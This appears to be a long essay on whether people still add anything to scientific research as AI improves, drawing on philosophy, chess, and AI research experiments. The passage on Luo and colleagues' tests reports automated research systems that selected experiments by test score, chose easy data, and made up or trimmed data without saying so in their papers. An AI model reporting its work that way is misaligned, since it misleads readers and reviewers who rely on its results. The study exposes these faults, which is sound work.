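They raise a serious difficulty with their own forecast. Researchers develop expertise by struggling with hard problems themselves, and only a minority of those who train become top experts. If AI does the work people used to learn from, it is unclear where the next supervisors will come from. The authors also cite evidence that habitual reliance on AI may weaken creativity, and they fear that automation will discourage students from taking advanced degrees. Meanwhile, the need for supervisors could grow, since more AI-generated research means more results for experts to review.

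Laboratories have little reason to solve this problem on their own. A doctoral student may spend months on analyses that an AI could finish in an afternoon. A laboratory that uses the AI instead saves money now, but as a result, some other laboratory can't find an experienced supervisor perhaps fifteen years later.

Universities could pay to train researchers even if the students' work had no other use. Mathematics students already learn by proving theorems that others proved centuries ago. This kind of practice can teach people to check an argument or spot a badly designed experiment. It is less likely to teach them which unsolved problems deserve years of work, because someone else has already judged that the exercises are worth solving. Students would also need a reason to spend a decade training for a job that machines might have taken over by the time they were ready.

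## The argument that people are needed even if machines do better

One reason to train researchers anyway is that somebody may have to understand what the machines find. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Hoda Heidari works on machine learning and Aydin Mohseni on the philosophy of science, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They imagine an oracle that correctly answers every request, such as for a vaccine or a proof, but never explains why its answers are right. They think we should use the answers, but that if we relied on the oracle, nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle went away.

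They deliberately assume that AI does the core tasks of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, so better performance alone can't refute their argument. They don't assume that AI is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the aims people want it to.

Proponents of this argument mainly claim that one indispensable aim of science is for people to build a lasting, collective understanding of the world that serves human ends and values. They conclude that people should go on leading research even when machines would do it better.

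### What people would have to understand

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three parts. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limits. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. *Capability retention* is the community's ability to keep doing the work without depending completely on one AI system. Engineers would have only comprehension if they could explain why a bridge designed by AI stands up but couldn't find a flaw in the design or design another bridge without the program.

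Understanding is "collective" when it is spread across people who can question one another, so nobody has to grasp everything. It is "durable" when each generation teaches the next the ability to understand. A field could therefore keep all its results but lose its understanding if the people who could check the results retired and nobody replaced them.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about human understanding. The *intrinsic* reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The *instrumental* reason is that people who understand the world can anticipate and correct failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on. An AI that has been right so far might go wrong in a new field, or pursue aims that aren't ours, and people can't rule this out by asking the same AI. The reason from *self-determination* is that a society governs itself only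 if its members decide together what to pursue, which they can't do if they can't contest what they are told.

### Knowledge or understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether scientific progress requires understanding. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, while Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Suppose AI systems filled an archive with a thousand correct findings that nobody could explain. Bird would count each finding as progress. Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and count the archive as only potential progress until people can explain the findings and build on them.

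Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*. They point out that AlphaFold doesn't reveal why proteins fold as they do, and they conclude that an oracle of correct predictions "would not actually be doing science". But they limit their paper to fundamental science, which they define as research aimed at understanding rather than prediction or application alone. Their conclusion about the oracle follows from that definition, and it matters little to someone who wants a cure for malaria.

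Heidari and Mohseni's claim is harder to dismiss because it also covers applied research and allows science to have aims other than understanding. They still have to show that understanding is indispensable, and their reason is that a community without it could no longer direct or correct its own science. This relies again on the instrumental and self-determination arguments, so the philosophical dispute about progress settles less than it first seems to.

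Ortmann, whom they cite as a critic, argues that relying on AI requires only that somebody has established its reliability. They reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is a separate aim. Both sides could be right, since it may be rational for a patient to trust a program's diagnosis and still be a pity that no doctor can explain it.

### The test, applied to a drug

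Heidari and Mohseni turn their principle into a two-part test for handing research tasks to AI.

1. People may delegate a task only if scientists, as a community, can still understand the results, defend them and challenge them without the AI's help, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. Judgments about which questions matter and what findings mean must stay with people who answer for them.

Under the second part, public institutions and the people affected by research decide its goals and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

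Suppose a health ministry, after consulting patients, decides to look for a drug against a kidney disease. An AI system can propose thousands of molecules, but a named researcher chooses which to pursue, gives her reasons, and can reject the molecule the system ranks highest. The AI can run many of the analyses and check that the results reproduce, and this checking is the step that can be delegated most under the test. The researchers then decide what the results mean, preferably before they see the AI's interpretation, because it might influence theirs. Their doctoral students work without AI until they can do the work and judge it themselves.

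Suppose clinical trials show that the drug works, but nobody can find out why. The researchers can defend the trial, and others can contest it. Heidari and Mohseni would still let doctors prescribe the drug. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. The paper reporting the drug would have to state that the finding is verified but not understood.

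The first part of the test is therefore weaker than it sounds. In this case it mainly limits what people may claim to understand, though it is worded as a limit on what they may hand over. A company could let AI do most of the work, label it honestly and leave the explaining to someone else.

Nobody can see whether a researcher formed a hypothesis before or after she asked an AI, so Heidari and Mohseni want to check what people can do afterwards, in oral examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. They apply this standard to themselves. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude identified four of their main objections, and that the wording of the two-part test started from its suggestions. Their standard permits this use of Claude as long as they can defend the test without its help.

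### Labels, and an exception for emergencies

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap between verified and understood findings:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether anyone can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands admits this.
- Funders and universities pay for and credit the work of explaining such findings.
- That work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, that many others depend on, or that affect what people decide to pursue.

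If a second team designed a treatment on the assumption that the kidney drug works, they would have to mention in their paper that nobody knows why it works.

Heidari and Mohseni suggest that the gap is one indicator of how much a field depends on AI, but it is easy to misread because it can widen even as people understand more. Suppose a field verifies 1,000 results in one year and people come to understand 200 of them. The next year it verifies 2,000, and people understand another 200. They now understand 400 out of 3,000, so the share has fallen from 20% to about 13% even though the number has doubled. Whether they should worry depends mostly on which findings they have missed, so the rule about priorities is the most useful of the four.

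Doctors don't need an exception to use a drug that nobody understands, because the ordinary rules already allow it. The exception, which Heidari and Mohseni call an urgent-need track, is for research that skips the work of understanding altogether. During a deadly epidemic, for example, people might leave both the investigation and the interpretation to AI. Four conditions apply:

- The stakes are exceptional.
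- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide democratically to suspend the requirement.
- They disclose the suspension.
- The results get priority for later explanation.

The requirement that people direct the research stays in force throughout.

The first two conditions would be hard to apply. Cancer kills millions of people every year, so patients could reasonably argue that the stakes of cancer research are always exceptional. A vote during an epidemic could take weeks, which would be too slow, unless a parliament had decided in advance which emergencies qualify.

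### Five objections

Heidari and Mohseni reply to five objections, and some of their replies depend on the fact that people can't yet confirm what AI systems are aiming at. If researchers solved alignment and could prove it, they accept that the instrumental reason would weaken, while the other two would be unaffected.

The most serious objection is that slower science means more deaths. If machines could cure a disease years sooner, patients shouldn't have to wait for scientists to follow the reasoning. The main reply is that they usually wouldn't have to, because doctors can use the cure while researchers work out why it works. This reply doesn't depend on distrust of AI, so it would hold even if AI were verified to be aligned. Heidari and Mohseni add that people who deploy what they don't understand give up the ability to foresee and correct the consequences, and that humanity must be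 able to rebuild the systems it depends on. These points would be much weaker if a trustworthy AI could foresee and correct the consequences for us, though people might still need to rebuild a perfectly aligned system after a war destroyed it. The authors concede that money spent explaining drugs that already work isn't spent on finding new ones.

A second objection is that everyone already depends on experts. Few patients know how their medicines work. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when we rely on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the subject, and others can question her and hold her to account. When no person understands an AI's result, there is no such expert to question or hold to account. Alignment wouldn't change this, but it would make the lack of human understanding much less dangerous. The remaining reasons to object would be that people value understanding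 in itself or as part of governing themselves.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that science aims at *human* understanding, so understanding that stays inside a machine doesn't serve that aim, even if AI systems joined the scientific community and their understanding counted as the community's own. This argument holds even if the systems are verified to be aligned, but only because the principle specified human understanding from the start. Heidari and Mohseni also note that AI systems currently stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as the community sanctions its members. They admit that this could change, and that people would then have to decide how to share the job of directing research with machines.

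The fourth objection is that an AI that knew our values perfectly could choose our research questions for us. Heidari and Mohseni compare this with an election whose result a computer can predict with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner wouldn't replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted. They draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that deliberation among the people affected settles which scientific questions are significant.

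Heidari and Mohseni's comparison with cancelling an election is their strongest reply. The objection already assumes that the AI knows perfectly what people want, and proving its good intentions wouldn't change the fact that nobody had voted. But the comparison makes present-day science seem more democratic than it is. Part of the objection is that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little public input, so replacing a grant committee with an AI would take away much less than cancelling an election. Heidari and Mohseni respond that the public should have more say. They also allow people to delegate routine choices to AI if people set the standards and keep real authority to reject what it proposes.

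A final objection is that science has always lost understanding. Few researchers, for example, could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that earlier losses usually left the understanding with other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, and that people still judged the results. They accept even the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because people understood its strategy. But AI can take over the entire research cycle, including the criticism through which people would catch its mistakes. Verified alignment would make the missing criticism less worrying, but it wouldn't restore people's understanding.

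### The mathematicians' version

Mathematicians have taken up this argument more publicly than most other scientists, perhaps because AI has affected them so much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces the fear of replacement to a mistaken belief that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems.

Sixteen researchers set out the profession's concerns in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), following a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration describes proof as a source of certainty and understanding, and warns that automation could make mathematicians permanently lose broader understanding of their field. It reserves credit and responsibility for people, and suggests that preserving these values may be worth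 delaying results.

However, much of its case rests on the faults of current AI. Two of its main complaints are that AI systems produce convincing but wrong proofs and fail to cite the work they draw on. Better systems might not have these faults. The signatures show that many mathematicians care about understanding, but they can't show that mathematics would go badly without it.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Fields Medal winner Terence Tao assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics. He observes that solving problems used to advance the other goals of mathematics too. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, trained students in it and eventually added something new to the textbooks. AI can produce the solution without any of this.

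Tao took the point further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026. He argued that solving problems is only a means, and that optimising blindly for it alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". According to The Indian Express, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape but aren't the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, so a machine that solves a problem too quickly may prevent people from having the ideas they would have had while working on it. His own education fits this description. In the essay he recalls struggling through frustrating papers by Jean Bourgain and coming to understand how Bourgain thought.

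*Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) is more cheerful than Tao's essay of almost the same title. It asks whether, if AI helps to prove Goldbach's conjecture, "will that be all that bad?" It probably won't be, since mathematicians can still look for other proofs of a theorem after a machine has proved it. But they may have less reason to try if the profession gives most of its credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Researchers may also stop sharing promising ideas. In a passage that Willison quotes, Tao warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians could reduce both problems by changing what they reward.

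Tao worries about practical harm too. A week after the Caltech lecture, he spoke at UCLA about power grids, drug development and chip design. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports his fear that an AI's solution could satisfy the mathematical model without being what people wanted, because the system had exploited a gap in the model. People who understood the grid could then prevent a blackout, which is a much stronger reason to keep them than the pleasure of understanding it. That reason would weaken if people could verify that the AI was aligned with what they wanted.

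### Needed for what?

In Heidari and Mohseni's argument, people are needed for research in the sense that a reader is needed for reading. If the aim is for people to understand the world, no machine can achieve it for them. Heidari and Mohseni don't claim that people improve the results of research or that it would stop without them, and their argument could hold even if neither were true. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also distinguished understanding from work that machines can do, at a symposium covered in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). He said that perhaps we can outsource thinking in the next few years, but we have to do the understanding ourselves.

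That is true, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share the aim. A patient who wants only the kidney drug can agree and still prefer the faster laboratory. The intrinsic reason therefore shows that people's absence would be a loss, but not how many lives or how much money would be worth giving up to avoid it.

The instrumental reason supports the claim that people are needed in the ordinary sense, because things would go worse without people who understand them. But it holds only as long as nobody can confirm an AI's reliability and aims without human checks, which may be a very long time.

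Self-determination is a reason people would be needed even if the machines had no faults. A society's research priorities, however wise, aren't its own choice if no person consents to them. This makes people necessary for legitimate authority, but it doesn't require them to do the research. Heidari and Mohseni overstate the connection when they write that we can't contest what we don't understand. A town can turn down a chemical plant without knowing any chemistry. Its residents only need to know what the plant would do to them and have someone they trust check the company's claims.

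Even a community that wanted to understand science fully might need students more than researchers. People learn calculus without having discovered it, and they might learn a machine's findings the same way if it taught them well. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help, but they doubt that people can stay able to judge research without practising it. They cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. One experiment on programming is weak evidence about all of science, but if the result generalises, some people will have to keep doing research without AI to remain good judges of it.

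## Does adding a person still improve the work?

Carter expects people to stop improving AI's research because they stopped improving computers' play in chess. Chess is a good test case because people have played alongside computers for almost thirty years and every game ends in a clear result. Garry Kasparov started the practice in 1998, a year after losing a match to a computer. He and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each consulted a computer during the games, and they drew 3–3.

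### Chess with a human partner

In *freestyle* chess, any combination of people and computers can enter. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win a freestyle tournament on the website Playchess in 2005. Their ratings of 1685 and 1398 were ordinary for club players, yet they beat teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Computers playing alone did worse. Only one reached the later rounds, where a grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

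The human advantage soon shrank. In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the main stage of a tournament in the same series, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), published before the finals. By 2017 a chess engine had won a freestyle tournament outright, and the best human-computer team had come third. Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with the right person could beat the best computers. One tournament doesn't disprove this, but in 2005 two club players had been enough for a team to win.

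If people still add anything, it should show in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and a championship final can last almost three years. Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th world championship with four wins and twelve draws, in a final where 87% of games were drawn. He told an interviewer that success depended on having the time and patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (The Washington Times, 2016).

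Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, gives an example of such an idea in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one position, the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that the opponent could hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, further ahead than the engines could search, and he won it.

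Edwards had less luck in the world final. Against Sergey Osipov, he planned to lure one of Black's pawns forward, and he needed 37 moves to get it part of the way. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn. He won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins was due to a clerical error.

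In the next final, 126 of the 136 games were draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). The other ten counted as wins because one player, a former champion, died before finishing them. His opponents in those ten games shared the title, while the six who had already drawn with him finished half a point behind. In the following final, 54% of the games had finished at the time of the next year's report, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026).

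These draws show that one person's ideas no longer beat another's, but they don't quite show that a person adds nothing to an engine, because every entrant is a person using an engine. Testing that would require matching correspondence champions against engines playing alone. Even then, if perfect play leads to a draw, as many players suspect, no partner could improve on an engine that already draws every game. People can still make the play worse, though. In American Chess Magazine (2023), Edwards warns players against choosing openings out of habit, since his own favourite defence now risks a loss.

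Carter is therefore mostly right about chess, where the best possible result, a draw, is also a common one. Research has no equivalent result, so a person might still improve an AI's research even if they add nothing to its chess.

### When a combination beats its parts

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments outside chess. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but hard to attribute to chance.

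When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. One likely reason is that someone who is worse at a task is also worse at telling when to overrule the AI.

The experiments mostly covered short tasks, such as sorting images or making forecasts, and they predate today's systems. Still, they suggest that a person is most likely to improve research by doing the steps that people still do better than AI, so it matters which steps those are.

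### Having ideas

Proposing hypotheses might be one of them. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 121,640 recent preprints, papers that scientists post online, usually before peer review. They extracted the puzzle and its background from each preprint, left out the original hypotheses, and had 26 AI models propose new ones. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would want to adopt them, and 6,749 scientists did.

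Models that don't reason at length before answering came up with much the same ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. But every model was less likely than people to propose a *null hypothesis*, a claim that one thing has no effect on or relationship with another. People don't propose many either. Null hypotheses matter because if no one asks whether a popular treatment does nothing, it may stay in use for decades.

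This is a real difference between people and the models, but it may be easy to remove. Bao and colleagues measured what models propose when nobody asks them specifically for null hypotheses, and a laboratory could ask for them. Somebody would still have to judge which ones are worth testing, since it is easy to produce thousands of dull ones.

The scientists' ratings are weaker evidence that people have better ideas. Scientists were more willing to adopt an AI's idea if it resembled their own, even though they considered such ideas less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas but didn't rate the ideas' quality any lower, so some of the resistance looks like attachment to their own work. The scientists also rated the ideas before anyone had tested them, so the ratings don't show which ones were true.

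### Writing the whole paper

Other researchers have tested AI on complete projects. The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, turns a machine learning idea into a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a major conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

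That workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. Yamada and colleagues concluded that none of their three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at every stage. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others, at a higher total cost. But someone, or some program, would have had to pick the best three from a larger set. Even on their account, people made the project cheaper, which counts as improving performance.

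Leaving the selection to the system carries its own risks. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested a version of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, on a task they invented so that neither system could have found it online. The systems had to develop a method for sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule and write up the results.

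Machine-learning researchers set aside some *test data* and use it only at the end, to find out how a method handles examples it hasn't seen. If they try many methods on the test data and report the best, the result looks better than it is. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst score, but left their other scores unchanged. Both systems tended to choose the experiments that now had high test scores, even though their other scores were poor.

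The systems also chose and reported data poorly. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four datasets on whatever list it received. The AI Scientist picked from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% when it couldn't. Both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up their own, without mentioning this in the paper.

Kasirzadeh later described this more harshly in Schmidt Sciences' *When Machines Learn to Imitate Science*, saying the systems invented data "simply to make performance look stronger than it was". The experiments don't establish that motive. In one case the reason recorded in the system's log was faster training or prototyping, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported only the most favorable measure.

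People can prevent some of this harm without reading every paper closely. Luo and colleagues had an AI model look for the faults. It was right 51% of the time, no better than chance, when it saw only the finished papers, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. A journal editor who requires the logs therefore improves the research, even if a program reads them.

### Two rejected papers

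Those systems ran on models that are now well out of date. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used newer models and gave them more time. They borrowed the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from.

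An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two questions for six days, with web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

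The agents did much worse at deciding what to do. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both first tried ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, then dropped them when the results were poor. One agent tested a few signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

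More criticism wouldn't have been enough to save the papers. The agents already had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the problems the human experts later considered most serious, but it listed them alongside trivial ones. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

A person might have helped a great deal here by reading an early review and telling the agent to drop its approach. That could have saved days of work on a paper that was bound to fail. This is a plausible guess that Kirgis and colleagues didn't test, since they wanted to know what agents could do alone, but the experiment would be easy to run.

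The rejections also warrant caution because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are a small sample, and some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They plan further tests with stronger models, which might do better.

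### The laboratories' own figures

Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own research suggest faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

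Both companies sell the systems they are rating, and no outsider has checked the figures. The figures also measure something slightly different from what a person adds. Claude might lead a project that a good researcher would have led better, or supervisors might add nothing to the projects they supervise. OpenAI's figure comes closer, because it suggests that many successes depended on help. But some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, and people may also have intervened in tasks that failed. To measure what a person adds, OpenAI would have to compare results on the same tasks with and without one.

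### A bound on the zeros

In August 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed record of a single result about the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The function's zeros are the inputs at which it equals zero, and the hypothesis states that the zeros that determine the primes all lie on one vertical line. Nobody had proved this, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this bound to 67.2%.

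Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about sixty copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

The new bound came from combining earlier results. In the 1970s Hugh Montgomery developed techniques for studying the zeros that assumed the hypothesis was true, and more recent papers removed that assumption. Claude combined this work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It set up a space of functions in which zeros on the line contribute positive terms and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. It then treated both kinds of zeros together, which Anthropic describes as the step that made the result possible.

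| Part of the work | What people supplied | What Claude supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The earlier papers | The way to combine them |
| Direction | The request, and a second request after the failures | All the mathematical choices |
| Persistence | Messages such as "keep going" | The 650 failed ideas and the search that followed |
| Checking | Review by two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts | A search for counterexamples, a comparison with 54 papers, and a fresh proof |
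| Writing up | A shorter note for experts, and help with the formal proof | The paper and most of the work in between |

Sumner's encouragement may have helped, since Claude was sceptical at first that it could make progress. But laboratories don't need to keep a person for that, because a timer could have sent the same messages. When Kirgis and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, they used a loop that automatically restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left.

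The checks gave other mathematicians good reason to believe the result, but they did not change Claude's bound. The most important human contribution was the earlier research, finished before Claude began.

Independent mathematicians took the result seriously. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that the problem had needed a new idea and that Claude seemed to have provided one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw the result as evidence that AI can do interesting research, not just solve problems that people give it. But Anthropic calls the bound an unintended by-product of the attempt on the hypothesis, so it is less clear that Claude recognised a promising problem and set out to solve it. We also can't tell from one success how often similar requests fail.

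Claude may have succeeded where the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed partly because feedback is clearer in mathematics. A result of 67.2% is plainly higher than 41.6%, and a proof with a gap is invalid. Claude's copies could therefore reject bad ideas without judging what would interest other researchers. The NeurIPS agents had to make that judgment, and they had no score to show them when they were wrong. The systems and the amount of effort also differed, so this explanation isn't certain.

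### What people still add

In research done entirely on computers, people now add little to the engineering. Even specialists underestimated how well AI agents could handle it. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who responded expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents got past every obstacle except one software bug.

People's advantage in judging ideas is also shrinking. Bao and colleagues found that standard AI judges agreed only weakly with scientists about which ideas were good. They then trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of comparisons between two biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist considered more novel. Conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better only 61% of the time. These are different tasks, so the figures don't show that the model judges better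 than people do. But the result does mean that a laboratory could collect scientists' judgments once and reuse them in thousands of projects.

The best reason to add a person now is to decide whether a project has gone wrong and should start again. An expert can often tell from a few pages, so helping could take little of her time. She also doesn't need to be better than the machine at anything else. A researcher who could never have run hundreds of experiments herself might still notice that they were testing the wrong thing.

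It is hard to say how long this will last. In freestyle chess, a machine playing alone first won a stage of the tournament after two years, and won outright after twelve. Anthropic's figure for how much work Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it doesn't measure how much people improve that work. More reasoning already helps with some of the weaknesses. In trial runs where Opus 4.8 didn't reason at length, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the original authors. With reasoning switched on, they read more and wrote better, but they still couldn't judge when to start again.

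## Can people rely on results that no one understands?

Two outside experts reviewed Claude's new bound on the zeros of the zeta function. Three months after Anthropic announced that bound, one of its mathematicians released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians certified the proof within about a day, though nobody had read all of it. Whether they were right depends on how they checked it. Doctors and engineers will face the same problem when AI systems produce drugs and designs that work for reasons nobody can explain.

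### A proof in six weeks

The hypothesis implies a limit on the error in a formula for counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The formula, from Carl Friedrich Gauss, gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000. If even one of the relevant zeros lay off the line, the error would sometimes become much larger. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have since proved many results that assume it.

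On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with an internal version of Claude. He also claimed to have proved a generalised version that covers a family of related functions. He released a four-page note and an archive of code for the proof assistant Lean, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The archive contained about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

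The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, according to Alpöge's timeline as summarised in the newsletter thezvi. Alpöge led at first. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. To study the primes up to a number X, it suggested linking about √X *theta lifts*, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. The primes up to a million would need a chain of about a thousand. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics.

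Claude had failed at the same problem in the summer, when the person prompting it gave it no mathematical direction. It may have succeeded this time because of the approach Alpöge chose. But the model may also have improved, and thezvi traces the start of the work to a result OpenAI announced on 6 October.

Alpöge published no written proof, and press reports soon repeated his claim that one would run to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said that he had been joking, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). But the code was real, and anyone with a large enough computer could check it.

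### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step in a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof.
3. Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps.
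4. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Most of Lean's software exists to help people write proofs. A mistake in that part does no harm, because the kernel checks its output. It also doesn't matter how the author found the proof. A step that Claude reached by luck or after a pointless detour would be just as valid.

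An author could still cheat by adding an axiom, since anyone can prove anything from a suitable assumption. To expose this, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an item from any non-empty collection without a rule for choosing. The third lets mathematicians group equivalent objects and treat each group as a single object.

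The statement itself comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which has more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems. In words, it is:

If the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

The negative even numbers are already known to be zeros of the zeta function, and the hypothesis doesn't concern them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported this formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year and a half before the proof, so nobody could have written it to suit Claude.

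On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" in the proof. They had worked through four questions from Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

- Is the statement right? Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
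- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
- Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this. Otherwise he might have given the name "Riemann hypothesis" to something easier.
- Is every step valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

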